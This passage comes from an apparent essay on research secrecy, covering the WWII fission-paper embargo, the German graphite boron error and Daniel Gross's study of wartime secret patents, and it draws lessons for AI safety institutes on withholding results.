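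Secrecy would then have protected the Allies by keeping German physicists from correcting their mistaken belief that graphite did not work. In the botulinum case, secrecy also kept an error from being corrected, but it did harm because American doctors needed to know that an existing antitoxin worked.

Later historical work suggests that the error mattered less than Weart supposed. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime results with modern data. They found that Bothe was wrong about carbon but right about German graphite, which contained about seven parts per million of boron, a very strong neutron absorber. Bothe had tried to correct for impurities by burning some graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped during the burning, so he attributed its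 absorption to the carbon. The German graphite, impurities included, had an absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American kinds.

A colleague in Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, perhaps because the German army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them. But the army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and decided that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the raw material for the purest graphite, since January 1940, and its steelmakers were severely short of coke of any kind.

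The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. Fermi burned some in the same month as Bothe and, like him, was puzzled by how little boron he found in the ash. Szilard guessed that the boron had escaped, but a physicist at the supplier rejected the idea for much the same reason as Bothe. The American reactor succeeded because of an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces, and the highest wartime priority for the manufacturer. Park and colleagues think Fermi's encouraging 1940 figure was close to the truth only because of errors in his method.

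They make a convincing case that Germany could not have built a practical graphite reactor in 1942, whatever its physicists had read in *Physical Review*. It is harder to know what those physicists would have asked for in 1940, when the army was under less pressure, if they had been sure that pure carbon worked. Secrecy probably deprived them of a useful clue, but not of a bomb. Grace came to a similar conclusion in 2015. According to MIRI, which had not had her findings separately vetted, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

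### What the silence gave away

Withholding the papers also alerted a Soviet physicist to the secret American project, which nobody seems to have intended. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had such a project. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research. Flyorov already believed a bomb was possible and had been trying to convince his colleagues, so the missing papers strengthened his case but did not give him the idea.

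The letter probably achieved little. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books doubts that it would have been enough. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), recorded for the museum, Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October 1941 but the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence about German work arrived.

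Holloway also describes a paper published before physicists began withholding fission research. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a method for calculating how much material a bomb would need, though he had wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that about ten kilograms would be enough. A journal ban could not undo that or stop spies.

A gap in published research reveals the most when it covers a single subject. MIRI's 2018 rule revealed less because it kept harmless results private along with the worrying ones.

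### Secret patents

The fission papers were few, and their effects depended on a handful of people. Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022) studies secrecy on a much larger scale. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and it would not grant a patent until the order ended. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison, and there was no appeal.

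Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications. A recommendation from one of them was enough to make an invention secret, but all four had to agree to release it. According to one wartime memo, there was a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave the secrecy order in place. Conjecture's rules also favored secrecy. In November 1945 the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

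Gross relied on differences in how long patents were kept secret, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 might do so for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with public ones from the same year and field, and looked separately at about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not make secret. If secrecy itself held back later inventors, the effect should have been largest for the early patents.

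For inventors and companies without wartime research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940, after adjusting for citations to comparable public patents. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public. The loss of citations was greatest among inventions from three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than prevented it permanently. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so the data miss some early follow-on work, but Gross got similar results when he counted how often new technical words appeared in later patent titles.

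Government research contractors showed no detectable loss, possibly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners, such as military suppliers. But they also had a guaranteed customer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

Companies that received secrecy orders at high rates also became less likely to patent in the same fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this less likely because large companies, where the effect was weaker, would find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

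To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

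The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in public patents and books than other new words until 1945, when their use suddenly rose. Other wartime security rules may also have helped. The test cannot detect spying or show how much harm the orders prevented. Gross also excluded the patents of the American atomic bomb project, whose secrets Soviet agents obtained while the public knew nothing.

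### What a small institute could copy

An institute today resembles Breit's committee more than the Patent Office, since it cannot send anyone to prison. Several of the committee's methods would still work. An institute could record the date of a withheld result so that its author eventually gets the credit, let selected outsiders read it, and expect to publish once the danger has passed. Gross's results give some support to a time limit, because the damage to later work was smaller when secrecy was short. A compensation fund like Szilard's would also help junior biosecurity researchers who worry that secret work leaves them with nothing to show an employer.

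Breit had advantages that an institute lacks. He needed the cooperation of only a few editors and laboratories, and the fall of France convinced them that secrecy was needed. The number of groups was just as small in 1939, yet one refusal was enough to wreck the plan. There are far more AI researchers, and they can publish online without asking an editor. The wartime programme also had enough people to check one another's work. Universities, companies and a government laboratory all tested American graphite, whereas a secret project at a small institute may have only a few people who can find its mistakes.

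The physicists also knew whom they wanted to keep their results from. If an enemy wrongly believed that graphite was useless, the Allies gained. But if an alignment researcher finds a mistake in a company's safety methods, keeping the correction secret would protect nobody, because a company that wrongly believes its AI is safe endangers everyone, including the researcher. The researcher might still have reason to tell the company before the public.
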